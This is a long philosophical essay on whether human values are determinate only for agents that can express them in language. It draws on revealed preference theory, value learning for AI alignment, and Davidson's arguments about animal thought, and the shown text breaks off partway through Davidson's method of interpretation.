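# Whether human values are determinate only for agents able to represent them linguistically

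## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what a human value is. Some hold that a person has a definite value only if she can put it into words. Others derive preferences from what people choose, whether or not those people can speak. A third group places values in the mind or brain, and holds that what people say and do reveals them imperfectly. The dispute is older than AI, but it now has a practical side because engineers are building systems to act on what people value, and these systems have to reach conclusions about situations where nobody has seen the person choose.

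### Ana's 300 evenings

Ana, an invented person, drives to an early shift before sunrise. If she leaves work on time, she drives home in daylight and eats dinner with her family. If she works overtime, she drives home in the dark and misses dinner. She could have worked overtime on 300 evenings, and she left on time on all of them. An AI assistant has the record of those evenings and no other information about her. She now asks it whether to take a two-year job abroad. The pay is about the same, she would walk to work, and her family would stay behind.

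Three explanations fit the record. Ana may value time with her family, in which case the assistant should advise against the job. She may dislike driving at night, in which case it should advise her to take it. Or she may go home out of habit, in which case her evenings give the assistant no reason to advise either way.

Simple arithmetic shows how completely the family explanation and the driving explanation are tied. Let *f* be the number of family dinners in a day, *d* the number of drives in the dark, and *w*, between 0 and 1, the weight of family dinners against night driving. Suppose a day is worth R = *w*·*f* − (1 − *w*)·*d* to Ana.

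| Kind of day | *f* | *d* | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home on time | 1 | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Overtime | 0 | 2 | 2*w* − 2 |
| Job abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going home beats overtime by exactly 1 whatever *w* is, so another 300 evenings of the same sort would teach the assistant nothing about *w*. But the present job beats the job abroad only if *w* is above one half, so the advice depends on *w*, the one number that the record does not determine.

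R is a *reward function*, which gives each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. The record of evenings is a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions. *Value learning* is the set of methods an AI system uses to work out what people want from evidence about them. One family of these methods, inverse reinforcement learning, computes a reward function from trajectories. *Extrapolation* means concluding what a person values in situations that no recorded trajectory covers, such as the job abroad.

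A habit such as "do what you did yesterday" produces the same 300 evenings without a reward function. The data do not show which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes, so the assistant needs a *normative assumption* about this to treat the evenings as habit or as a lapse that Ana would regret.

"Preference" and "value" also need separate definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ana prefers X to Y". Here a *preference* is a ranking of one option over another, which Ana need not endorse or put into words. A *value* is whatever matters to her about the options and so explains the ranking. Ana's evenings show that she prefers home to overtime, but not what she values about being at home. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper critical of preference-based methods, makes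 the general complaint that an ordering of A over B over C does not represent why anyone holds it.

### Not knowing and there being nothing to know

Nobody can tell from the record which explanation of Ana's evenings is true, but there may still be a fact about which one is. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) defines terms for this distinction. Observations *underdetermine* a theory if they are consistent with it but do not entail it. This is a matter of logic, and the assistant's observations plainly underdetermine the explanations of Ana's evenings. *Indeterminacy* is a claim about the world: the observations are consistent with several theories, and there is no independent fact about which is correct. Ana's values are *determinate* on a question if there is a fact about what she values there, whether or not anyone can discover it.

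Economics has a fairly clear example of indeterminacy. Many different utility functions (numerical scales of how much an agent wants things) fit the same choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, point out that most economists consider it meaningless to ask whether an agent's utility in one situation is twice her utility in another. Ana's case has the same feature. Doubling every value of R changes nothing, on the evenings or abroad, but if *w* is lowered from 0.9 to 0.1, she should take the job.

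So *w* looks like something the assistant merely doesn't know, and one well-chosen evening might reveal it. Suppose the employer had once offered a taxi home after overtime, so that staying late meant Ana missed a dinner but had no extra night drive. Going home would then beat overtime by *w* rather than by 1, and if driving was all she minded, a small bonus would have kept her at work.

A defender of indeterminacy can reply that the taxi evening never happened. Ana may have no settled disposition about it, let alone about two years abroad, and her choice might depend on how someone worded the offer. The *Preferences* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incomplete preference. Some have exactly one resolution, which the person could reach by reflection or by learning more. Some have several, and it is open which one the person will reach. Others have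 none, as when someone cannot say whether the loss of the Giza pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. There is already an answer for the assistant to find only when there is exactly one resolution. Ana's preferences could be determinate about dinner tonight but not about the job.

According to *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, the philosopher W. V. Quine used physical facts as a general test to distinguish underdetermination from indeterminacy. When two incompatible accounts fit all possible evidence, the choice between them is merely underdetermined if they differ over what is going on in the world, and indeterminate if every physical fact is compatible with both. Quine considered the choice between rival theories in natural science underdetermined, and the choice between rival accounts of what a language's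 predicates denote indeterminate. Applied to Ana, the test is whether a woman who stays for her family and a woman who avoids the dark road would have to differ physically somewhere, for instance in their brains. If so, there is a fact about which of them Ana is, even if no one ever detects it.

Dietrich and List use a case from the economist Amartya Sen that resembles Ana's. A dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one when the host offers large, medium and small. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. Politeness would explain this, but so would a fear of disapproval or an elaborate preference for apples in particular contexts. Dietrich and List deny that this means no explanation is correct. The explanations involve different processes in the guest's head, suggest different answers to an honest question, and may predict different choices in situations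 nobody has yet observed. This is a good argument against concluding that there is no fact about which explanation is correct just because the choices fit several. It does not establish that there is a fact in every case, and Dietrich and List do not claim that it does.

### Four positions

The *constitutive claim* is that an agent has determinate values only if it can represent them in language. Donald Davidson and other philosophers argued for a similar view in the 1970s and 1980s. Ana's dog has run to the door on the same 300 evenings, but it has no language, so on this view there is no fact about whether it values her company rather than its food or its routine. Whether Ana meets the condition depends on how strictly it is read. If a general command of language is enough, she meets it and may well have a definite *w*, though language is necessary and not sufficient. If she must be able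 to put the particular value into words, then whatever she cannot put into words about two years away from her family is not yet definite. When the assistant asks her, her answer may partly settle what she values instead of reporting something already settled.

The weaker *evidential claim* is that values may exist without language, but others cannot learn them well without it. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, defends a related claim, that linguistic communication is necessary for "robust" value alignment between any two agents, human or artificial. His model is a car owner and a mechanic who acts for the owner. The two want different things, and the trouble comes largely from what one knows and the other does not. He argues that complex gaps of this kind need a rich means of passing information, and that language is uniquely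 rich. On this view, the way to learn Ana's values is to ask her. The taxi evening shows why "well" matters in the evidential claim. Conduct can sometimes break a tie, but arranging or waiting for the right situation takes longer than asking a question.

On the *behavioural view*, preferences are patterns in choice, or observers can infer them from choice alone. Dietrich and List separate two ideas here. An economist can use only choices as evidence without believing that choices are all there is. The radical version holds that economics should recognise nothing beyond choices and their patterns. On this version, Ana's record shows only that she chose home over overtime, and there is no further question about her reasons. Whether there is a fact about her preference regarding the job abroad then depends on whether "choice" includes what she would choose if someone offered her the job.

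The *internalist view* is that values are states of the mind or brain, which words and choices both reveal imperfectly. Dietrich and List defend a version of it called "mentalism". They argue that preferences have the same standing in economics as electrons have in physics, because nobody sees them directly but the best theories need them. They reject the idea that brain science could replace talk of preferences. The philosopher of economics Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, likewise takes preferences to be evaluations that a person makes, all things considered, and calls the theory that equates them with choices "completely untenable". An internalist assistant would treat both Ana's dinners and her own account as evidence. It would not simply defer to her account, because "I come home for my family" sounds better than "I hate that road", and Ana may believe it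 even if it isn't true.

Some of these positions are compatible. An internalist can easily accept the evidential claim, and can also accept the constitutive claim if the inner states in question are themselves language-like. Whether an internalist can accept the constitutive claim therefore depends largely on what "linguistic" means.

### What "linguistic" can mean

The most demanding sense of "language" is a public language, such as English or a sign language. *Animal Minds*, a philosophical paper on creatures without speech, opposes what it calls "lingualism", the thesis that animals lack beliefs, desires and intentions because the very concepts of these states require language. The paper limits "language" to public languages and explicitly excludes any inner code. In this sense, the constitutive claim excludes both Ana's dog and infants.

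Another sense concerns how an agent's concepts fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes the hypothesis that thinking takes place in a mental language whose words combine into sentences. On this view, the mental words for whales and for mammals combine into the thought that whales are mammals, and the meaning of that thought depends on its parts and their arrangement. A creature could have a mental language without ever uttering anything. If this is what the constitutive claim requires, it might exclude very few animals, and psychologists would have to find out which ones.

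The least demanding sense is the ability to communicate. Bacteria, bees and primates all send signals, as LaCroix notes, and a dog that scratches at the door is communicating something. LaCroix does not count this as language, which he says requires signals with conventional meanings that combine in more than a trivial way. "Cute dog" combines trivially, since it picks out whatever is both cute and a dog; a full language also has words that change how other words work. He also thinks the main purpose of language is to share information, whereas Noam Chomsky thinks it is to express thought. LaCroix's "linguistic communication" therefore combines shared signals, sentence-like structure and communication.

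That bundle suits an argument about alignment, where one party has to learn from another, but it is less suited to asking whether a value exists. A sentence that Ana thinks but never speaks might be enough to give her a definite value, but the assistant would have nothing to read. So an argument that values need sentence-like thought does not show that an AI has to learn them from speech.

### Why alignment research often passes over the question

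Much work on value learning does not address this question because it starts by substituting preferences for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues that it dominates both the theory and the practice of AI alignment. The approach assumes, among other things, that a utility or reward function can represent a person's preferences and that those preferences adequately represent her values. The paper instead holds that people construct preferences from reasons and values, which are more basic.

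Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the substitution is. They chose four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citations and discarded any that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators answered thirteen questions about each paper. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. But 90% treat values as measurable, meaning that researchers can record them as data with negligible loss of precision.

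In the typical method in these papers, a model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks one, and the dataset stores that answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In that format, each of Ana's evenings would be "home" chosen and "overtime" rejected under all three explanations, so the entry would omit the differences between them.

The percentages deserve some caution. All four starting papers deal with learning from human preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to discuss preferences, and 82% is probably too high for alignment research as a whole. The annotators also found some questions hard. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 86% on preferences versus principles, but only 75% on whether it defines values at all. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, yet the fifteen rates in their table average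 about 70%. These problems don't overturn the broad finding that most of these papers measure something they have not defined.

Some researchers deliberately set the question aside. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Collin Burns and co-workers, who assume that nobody needs to settle the philosophy of human values before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. The assumption may be reasonable for that goal, since Ana wants to avoid a catastrophe whether she goes home for her family, for the road or out of habit, but it doesn't help an assistant advise her on the job abroad.

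## 1938 to 1982: economists define preference by choice

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could describe what shoppers buy without referring to anything in the shoppers' minds. Economists had once explained purchases by "utility", which they took to be pleasure or satisfaction and hoped to measure. By the 1930s many had given up on measuring it and kept only a ranking of the baskets of goods a shopper might buy. Samuelson wanted to do without the ranking too, because nobody could observe it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), a critique of the approach, describes Samuelson's plan to start from restrictions on observable choices and derive from them whatever the ranking theory implied about demand.

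*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the older theory, preference came first and choice followed from it. Samuelson's approach, which economists came to call "revealed preference theory", starts with choice and treats a preference ordering as just a formal way of representing it.

### When purchases are consistent

If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, Samuelson's condition rules out her buying B on another day when she can afford A. The condition compares only two baskets at a time, so she can satisfy it and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Samuelson could not derive all of the ranking theory from it, but Hendrik Houthakker did so in 1950 by extending the condition to chains of choices.

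In *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Varian (1982) showed how to use the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* to test whether purchase records are consistent. A shopper directly reveals a preference for A over B if she buys A when B would have cost no more. She reveals it indirectly if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. If she has revealed a preference for A over B in either way, the axiom requires that A cost at least as much as B when she bought B.

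Suppose someone buys rice and beans on two days. On the first day, rice costs 1 per unit and beans cost 2, and she buys four units of rice and one of beans, written (4, 1). On the second day, rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, and she buys (1, 4).

| Prices (rice, beans) | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6 | 9 | (4, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | (1, 4) |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | Not yet observed |

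She spent 6 each day and could not have afforded the other day's basket on either day, so she has revealed no preference between the two baskets, and her choices satisfy the axiom. She would have violated it if she had bought three units of beans on the first day and three of rice on the second. Each day she would have spent 6 on the more expensive food when she could have bought the other day's basket for 3.

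### What Afriat's function means

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies this kind of condition exactly when some utility function that rises with the quantity of each good fits the record. A function fits if the shopper never bought a basket when she could have afforded one with higher utility. Beck notes that Afriat also showed how to build such a function from the data.

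The construction gives each purchase *t* a utility level U*ₜ* and a positive number λ*ₜ*, roughly the utility of one more unit of money on that day. For every two purchases *s* and *t*, these numbers must satisfy

U*ₛ* ≤ U*ₜ* + λ*ₜ* × (cost of basket *s* at day *t*'s prices − amount spent on day *t*).

If the axiom holds, such numbers exist. We can then score any other basket by substituting it for *s*, computing the right-hand side for each day, and taking the smallest result.

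In the rice and beans example, if both λs are 1, (4, 1) has a utility of 0 and (1, 4) has a utility of *c*, the inequalities require only that *c* lie between −3 and 3. The utility of *x* units of rice and *y* of beans is then the smaller of *x* + 2*y* − 6 and *c* + 2*x* + *y* − 6. This function fits the buyer's record perfectly whether *c* is 2, which means she prefers the bean-heavy basket, or −2, which means she prefers the rice-heavy one.

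So Afriat's function is a compact description of purchases, not a measurement of satisfaction. Any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves the predictions unchanged. The function also need not correspond to any process in the buyer. She could make exactly the same two purchases by following the rule "spend two thirds of the money on whichever food is cheaper", without comparing two baskets. That rule does not determine what she buys when the prices are equal.

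### Predicting the next purchase

Varian's method identifies which purchases at new prices would be consistent with the buyer's earlier purchases. Suppose both foods now cost 1 and she has 5 to spend. If she spends all of it and buys *a* units of rice, she gets 5 − *a* units of beans.

1. Both old baskets cost 5 at the new prices, so she can afford either. Whatever she buys, she reveals a preference for it over (4, 1) and over (1, 4).
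2. By the axiom, the new basket cannot have cost less than (4, 1) on the day she bought (4, 1). At that day's prices it would have cost *a* + 2(5 − *a*), or 10 − *a*, and she spent 6. So 10 − *a* is at least 6, and *a* is at most 4.
3. The same argument applies to (1, 4). At the second day's prices the new basket would have cost 2*a* + (5 − *a*), or *a* + 5. So *a* + 5 is at least 6, and *a* is at least 1.

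To be consistent with the two purchases, she must therefore buy between 1 and 4 units of rice. Her budget alone would have allowed 0 to 5. The purchases give no reason to favour any amount between 1 and 4 over another. With the function above, her best purchase is (5 − *c*)/2 units of rice, which is 1 when *c* is 3, 2.5 when *c* is 0 and 4 when *c* is −3.

Economists usually want a single number. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whom Beck quotes, describe how they get one. Economists pick a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from observed choices, and maximise the resulting function in situations they have not observed. A common family would be *kxʳ* + (1 − *k*)*yʳ*, with *k* and *r* between 0 and 1. The two purchases fit only if *k* and *r* are both one half, which makes utility proportional to √*x* + √*y* and the forecast exactly 2.5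 units of rice. But the purchases alone only narrow the forecast to between 1 and 4 units, and it becomes exactly 2.5 because of the family the economist chose. Inverse reinforcement learning faces a similar problem when it computes a reward function from behaviour.

More observations can help if the buyer faces new prices. Buying (4, 1) again at the first day's prices would add nothing, just as a 301st evening would add nothing to Ana's record. Suppose the buyer had also once faced prices of 3 for rice and 4 for beans, and had bought (3, 2) for 17. At those prices the new basket would have cost 20 − *a*, so *a* could be at most 3. That purchase would also have refuted the square-root formula, which predicts about 3.24 units of rice and 1.82 of beans.

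All of this assumes that her preferences are stable. Hausman lists stability among the assumptions that economists rely on but don't usually state as an axiom. If her tastes can change overnight, the record does not rule out even 0 or 5. Her behaviour and the stability assumption together set bounds on the extrapolation, but choosing a point within those bounds requires something else.

### Sen's objection

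Even the bounds depend on how the economist describes the purchases. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised this kind of objection for decades, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). To infer a preference from a choice, an observer must already have a view of what the chooser believed and why she chose.

A person's choice depends on their beliefs as well as their preferences. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, describes two people who make the same choice with opposite preferences. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but eats at Bella Napoli because he wrongly thinks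 Vesuvio is closed.

Motives cause a different problem. In a passage from his 1977 essay, reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists use a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually does. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he adds, "must be a bit of a fool". Suppose the buyer gets her beans for a sick neighbour. Her purchases may satisfy the axiom, but they are poor evidence about her own welfare, and the forecast fails when the neighbour recovers, even if prices and income stay the same.

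Whether choices are consistent also depends on how the options are described. Sen's polite dinner guest, who never takes the largest apple on offer, chooses inconsistently if the options are described only by the size of the apple. The inconsistency disappears if taking the largest apple on the plate counts as a different option from taking the same apple when a larger one is there. The guest's choices do not settle whether to draw that distinction, so the economist has to decide.

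If economists describe options as finely as possible, rice on Monday and rice on Tuesday become different goods, and no purchase on Tuesday can conflict with one on Monday. Every shopper then passes the test, and earlier purchases no longer help predict the new one, whose range goes back to 0 to 5. To predict new choices from past ones, the economist has to assume that some differences between situations do not matter to the person, which is already an assumption about what she cares about.

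Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. For example, the buyer who always takes the more expensive food violates the axiom, but she is not confused if she treats a high price as a sign of quality.

### Recent defences

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this. She allows beliefs into the description of the options, which she calls "limited mentalism", but keeps preferences behavioural. According to Beck, her proposal requires the description to fit what the agent believes about the options and to include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Under such a description, Sam chose "avocado", so the wasabi problem disappears. She also thinks economics benefits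 from saying nothing about the psychology behind a choice, because it can then stay separate from psychology, avoid depending on doubtful theories of mental processes, and apply to agents that decide in very different ways.

Beck objects that the second requirement reintroduces motives without calling them motives. If some of the features a person believes an option has change her choices and others do not, the obvious explanation is that she cares about the ones that do. An economist who finds out which features belong in the description has therefore learned something about her motives. This seems right as far as prediction goes. Thoma can still reply that her method needs only the pattern of what the person would choose, not its cause, but that pattern includes choices nobody has observed.

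Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers a different objection. If preferring rice is nothing more than choosing rice, then "she chose rice because she prefers it" seems to explain the choice by citing that same choice, and it identifies no cause. Vredenburgh replies that the objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. On the unificationist view, an explanation can succeed by bringing many facts under a few patterns, as one utility function covering thousands of purchases would. This is a reasonable defence of what economists do with large datasets, but it helps less with unobserved cases, because every value of *c* from −3 to 3 unifies the buyer's two purchases equally well.

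### The case for mental preferences

Hausman thinks any version of the theory that can predict new choices already relies on mental states. If preference means actual choice, a person who has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast may have no preference between them, which he finds unacceptable. If it means what she *would* choose, an economist who says she prefers toast is attributing to her a disposition to choose it if she believed both were available. Hausman argues that such a disposition, which depends on a belief, is a mental preference.

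He also points out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. A voter prefers one winner to another, but who wins is not up to her. Her past votes between candidates P and Q help predict her vote between R and S only to the extent that they are evidence of what she thinks of R's and S's policies and personalities.

Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues in the other direction. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her as consistent, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee on days without meetings and tea on days with them. Thoma doubts that people normally have such detailed attitudes.

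Hausman replies that her behaviour is no more detailed, since all she did was drink coffee one day and tea the next. Beck answers that a mental preference need not be a conscious thought. It can be whatever mechanism in her responds to meetings, which is present even on days without one. If an economist has seen her only on mornings without meetings, he may give coffee the higher utility in every situation. That function is accurate as a summary of the record but false as a description of the mechanism, and it will fail on the day of the first meeting. I think Beck's example is the strongest point on the mentalist side for anyone who needs to extrapolate, because the two readings of the function differ only about the unobserved case.

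Dietrich and List draw on the practice of science in general to answer the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who made a case for "mindless economics" in 2008. On that view, two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List compare this to confusing archaeology's evidence with its subject, since archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived. Their comparison of preferences to electrons rests on three premises. The first is that the best economic theories refer to things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. The second is that a normal science provisionally accepts as real whatever its best theories refer to, unless there are independent reasons to doubt those theories. The third is that economics is a normal science.

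The argument is weakest in its clause about reasons for doubt. Hausman, who is on the same side, says that nobody has the complete and perfectly ordered preferences of the textbook and that economists are idealising when they assume them. The argument therefore supports the view that people have something that roughly plays the role of a preference, though it may have gaps exactly where an extrapolation depends on it.

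Dietrich and List also describe a case in which the dispute makes no practical difference. If there is no risk or uncertainty and an agent has well-behaved dispositions to choose from every set of options, exactly one preference ranking fits those dispositions. Behaviour then completely determines preference, but only because "behaviour" here includes every choice the agent would make.

### No speaker required

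The axiom, Afriat's construction and Varian's bounds take prices and quantities as inputs, so the buyer need not say anything. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* (Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues, 2020) applies similar methods to monkeys choosing between milkshakes. If preferences are patterns in choice, the constitutive claim is false of preferences, because a monkey can have them. Mentalists can also accept that animals have preferences. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that preferences, understood as dispositions that depend on beliefs, can belong to committees, animals and robots, and he limits his own mentalist account to human beings.

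A defender of the constitutive claim can accept this too, because the claim is about values, and a ranking can be definite even if there is no fact about the reason for it.

The defender's stronger argument concerns how the options are described. Thoma's limited mentalism requires the economist to describe them as the agent believes them to be. A shopper can explain that she mistook the wasabi for avocado. A monkey that reaches for the left-hand cup may be choosing the sweeter drink, the fuller cup or the left side. Further trials can distinguish these possibilities by moving the cups and changing their contents, but the experimenter still supplies the words "sweeter" and "fuller", and the trials leave open whether the monkey represents the drink in any such way.

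## 1970s and 1980s: philosophers argue that definite desires and values need language

In *Thought and Talk* (1975), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a creature that cannot interpret anyone's speech has no beliefs or desires. This claim goes further than saying that an experimenter would have difficulty finding out what a monkey wants when it chooses between cups. Davidson gave the example of a man who is offered an apple or a pear and takes the apple. The man may prefer apples to pears, red things to yellow ones, or whatever is on his left, or he may have thought the apple was more expensive. Davidson conceded that repeated trials can make some of these explanations more plausible than others, but they leave open when the man himself regards two options as the same.

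His thesis covers every *propositional attitude*, a state we report with a verb and a clause, such as "Ana hopes that the road is clear". He did not think that each attitude needs its own sentence, and he allowed that people have thoughts they cannot put into words. This is the looser reading of the constitutive claim, on which a general command of language is enough for having such attitudes.

### The dog at the oak tree

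Davidson's main example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and goes up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this happen. It rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that they would almost surely be right.

Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) adds that the oak is the oldest tree in sight. Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat climbed the oldest tree in sight, or that it climbed the same tree as last time. For a person, these are different beliefs, and a report of one can be true while a report of the other is false. Similarly, someone can intend to bite the apple in his hand without intending to bite the only apple with a worm in it, even if they are the same apple. Davidson could not see what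 would make one report about the dog true and another false, so he doubted that any of them described a belief.

One could report the dog's belief more loosely, by saying of the oak that the dog thinks the cat went up it. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the oak in some way of its own. If it thinks of the oak as a tree, it needs general beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and can burn. No specific list of beliefs is required, but without many beliefs of this kind, nothing makes the dog's belief a belief about trees. Similarly, to want to catch the cat, the dog needs beliefs about cats and about this one. On Davidson's view, a belief or desire has its *content*, meaning what it is about, only through its place in a network of other attitudes.

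This is a persuasive argument that beliefs need a network of other beliefs, but a much less persuasive one that they need language. A dog has expectations about how cats run, smell, climb and scratch, and these might be enough of a network for a rough belief about a cat. Davidson himself said that such considerations suggest only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if attitudes and sentences both have definite content, it does not follow that only sentences could supply the content of attitudes.

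Dogs do seem unable to have some beliefs and desires. Wittgenstein remarked that a dog can expect its master to beat it but cannot expect him to beat it tomorrow, and the lecture notes *Donald Davidson* present *Rational Animals* as a defence of that remark. Similarly, Ana's dog may want her to come through the door, but it is hard to see how it could want her not to spend two years abroad. These examples support the conclusion that there are limits to what a creature without language can want, which is weaker than the conclusion that it wants nothing.

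We also explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, which is awkward for the view that these require language. Davidson accepted that we do this, and compared the dog to a heat-seeking missile. Someone ignorant of engineering might predict the missile's path by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. The supposition would be justified but wrong, because the desire belongs to the people who built the missile. Davidson acknowledged that dogs behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. To deny that dogs have beliefs and desires, he therefore needed to identify something that thought requires and only language provides.

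### The argument from surprise

His candidate was the concept of belief. The argument has three premises:

1. A creature with any desire, intention or other attitude has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no desires. The inference is valid, and the network argument supports the premise that desires need beliefs. The other two premises are much more controversial.

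Davidson used an example about surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. In the example, he believes there is a coin in his pocket, but empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he must do more than lose his belief. He must notice that what he believed differs from what he now finds, which means believing that his earlier belief was false, and that is a belief about a belief. Davidson argued that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this one, though a creature without beliefs might still be startled.

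To link the concept of belief to language, Davidson argued that anyone who has the concept understands that a belief can be true or false, and so has the idea of a world independent of what anyone believes. Telling colours apart, learning to find food and reacting to new things as one did to old ones do not require this idea. Talking with others does, because two people who disagree must be thinking about the same thing. Davidson claimed that a creature could get the idea only by talking with others, but he wrote "I confess I do not know how to show this" and offered an analogy instead. A man bolted to the ground can tell in which direction an object lies but not how far away it is. To work out the distance, he would have to move and take a second bearing. Two creatures who react to the same object and talk to each other about it have such a second bearing on the world.

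He called this *triangulation*. In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig separates two uses Davidson made of it. One is the analogy just given, which concerns the concept of objective truth, and the other is an account of what a thought is about. When a dog salivates at the sound of a bell, the cause could be the bell, the vibrating air or the stimulation of its ears. Davidson proposed that a second creature responding to the same thing singles out the bell. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, objects that these reasons show at best that a thinker must be *capable* of triangulating, not that it has ever done so. Roskies adds that triangulation does not require speech, since two creatures could also act together on an object. She also argues that a creature must regard its partner as part of the outside world before the partner can help it form the idea of an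 outside world.

Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" changes its meaning between the premises. In a demanding sense, having the concept includes understanding that other people can have false beliefs. Children are usually thought to reach this stage at about four, but they say things like "I want the green monkey!" well before that, so they have desires without the concept. In an undemanding sense, it is enough to register that the world does not match what one expected. Infants and monkeys seem to do this, because they look longer at unexpected outcomes, and if so, the concept does not need language. An intermediate sense requires attributing beliefs to others as states that explain what they do. Roskies concedes that there is no compelling evidence that animals do this, but she finds no argument in Davidson that a believer has to be able to.

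A defender could say that the infants were only startled, since longer looking does not prove that an infant has thought "I was wrong", and a thermostat also registers a mismatch between its setting and the room. But this reply relies again on the demanding sense, in which it is implausible that every creature with a desire has the concept of belief, and the small child who wants the green monkey is a counterexample.

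### No evidence, or no desire?

Couto (2022) argues in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* that Davidson's commentators have misread him. On her reading, he showed only that we can never confirm that a speechless creature thinks. Attributing a belief to a dog is useful when it predicts what the dog does, but neither this nor anything else could establish that the dog literally has the belief. In this report's terms, she takes his claim to be closer to the evidential one than to the constitutive one.

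This fits Davidson's arguments better than his conclusions. In a footnote to *Rational Animals*, he says that he had given at least ten talks called "Why animals can't think", and that he was arguing in both the talks and the essay that only creatures with a language can think. Couto also quotes Davidson's remark in *Thought and Talk* that he has outlined "not an argument, but a proposal". But that remark is about a different idea, that having a thought amounts to being disposed to utter certain sentences. Davidson then gives what he regards as his real argument.

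Davidson could infer from a lack of evidence for a definite desire that there was no such desire, because he assumed that an observer in favourable circumstances can tell what an agent believes and wants. If an observer knew everything the dog does and would do, and still could not choose between two descriptions of its desire, then on this assumption the desire is indeterminate between them. An internalist has no reason to accept the assumption. The two descriptions might correspond to different states of the dog's brain, and then the case would be underdetermined rather than indeterminate under Quine's physical test. Davidson doubted that thoughts correlate systematically with brain states.

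### Solving for belief, desire and meaning together

If speech makes desires definite, there should be a way to work out a person's definite desires from what she says. Davidson described one in a 1980 essay, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). The interpreter starts without knowing what the person wants, what she believes or what her sentences mean. These are hard to work out separately, because her choices depend on her desires and beliefs together, and whether she accepts a sentence depends on what she believes and what the sentence means.

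In the 1920s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to separate belief from desire using a person's choices between gambles. Davidson could not use gambles, because an interpreter would have to understand much of a speaker's language before he could tell that she took a sentence to describe a gamble. He instead adapted the decision theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions and has no separate category of gambles. Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences that the interpreter does not yet understand. The interpreter's only evidence at the start is which of two sentences the speaker would rather have true.

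Suppose the interpreter is studying Ana, and *s* is her sentence for "My daughter is home for dinner tonight". Desirability in Jeffrey's theory works rather like the value of a piece of news. A logical truth, such as "she is home or she isn't", is no news at all, so it gets 0. It is also the average of its two halves, weighted by how likely Ana thinks they are:

prob(*s*) × des(*s*) + prob(not *s*) × des(not *s*) = 0

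If *s* has a desirability of 2 and its negation has −1, then Ana must give *s* a probability of one third. Intuitively, if bad news would disappoint her only slightly, she was already expecting it.

The interpreter proceeds roughly as follows.

1. He finds the logical words. By the equation, a sentence and its negation cannot both be better than a logical truth, or both be worse. Davidson turns this into a test that uses only rankings. If some word that joins pairs of sentences always produces the right pattern, it can only mean "not both". The words for "not", "and" and "or" can all be defined from that one.
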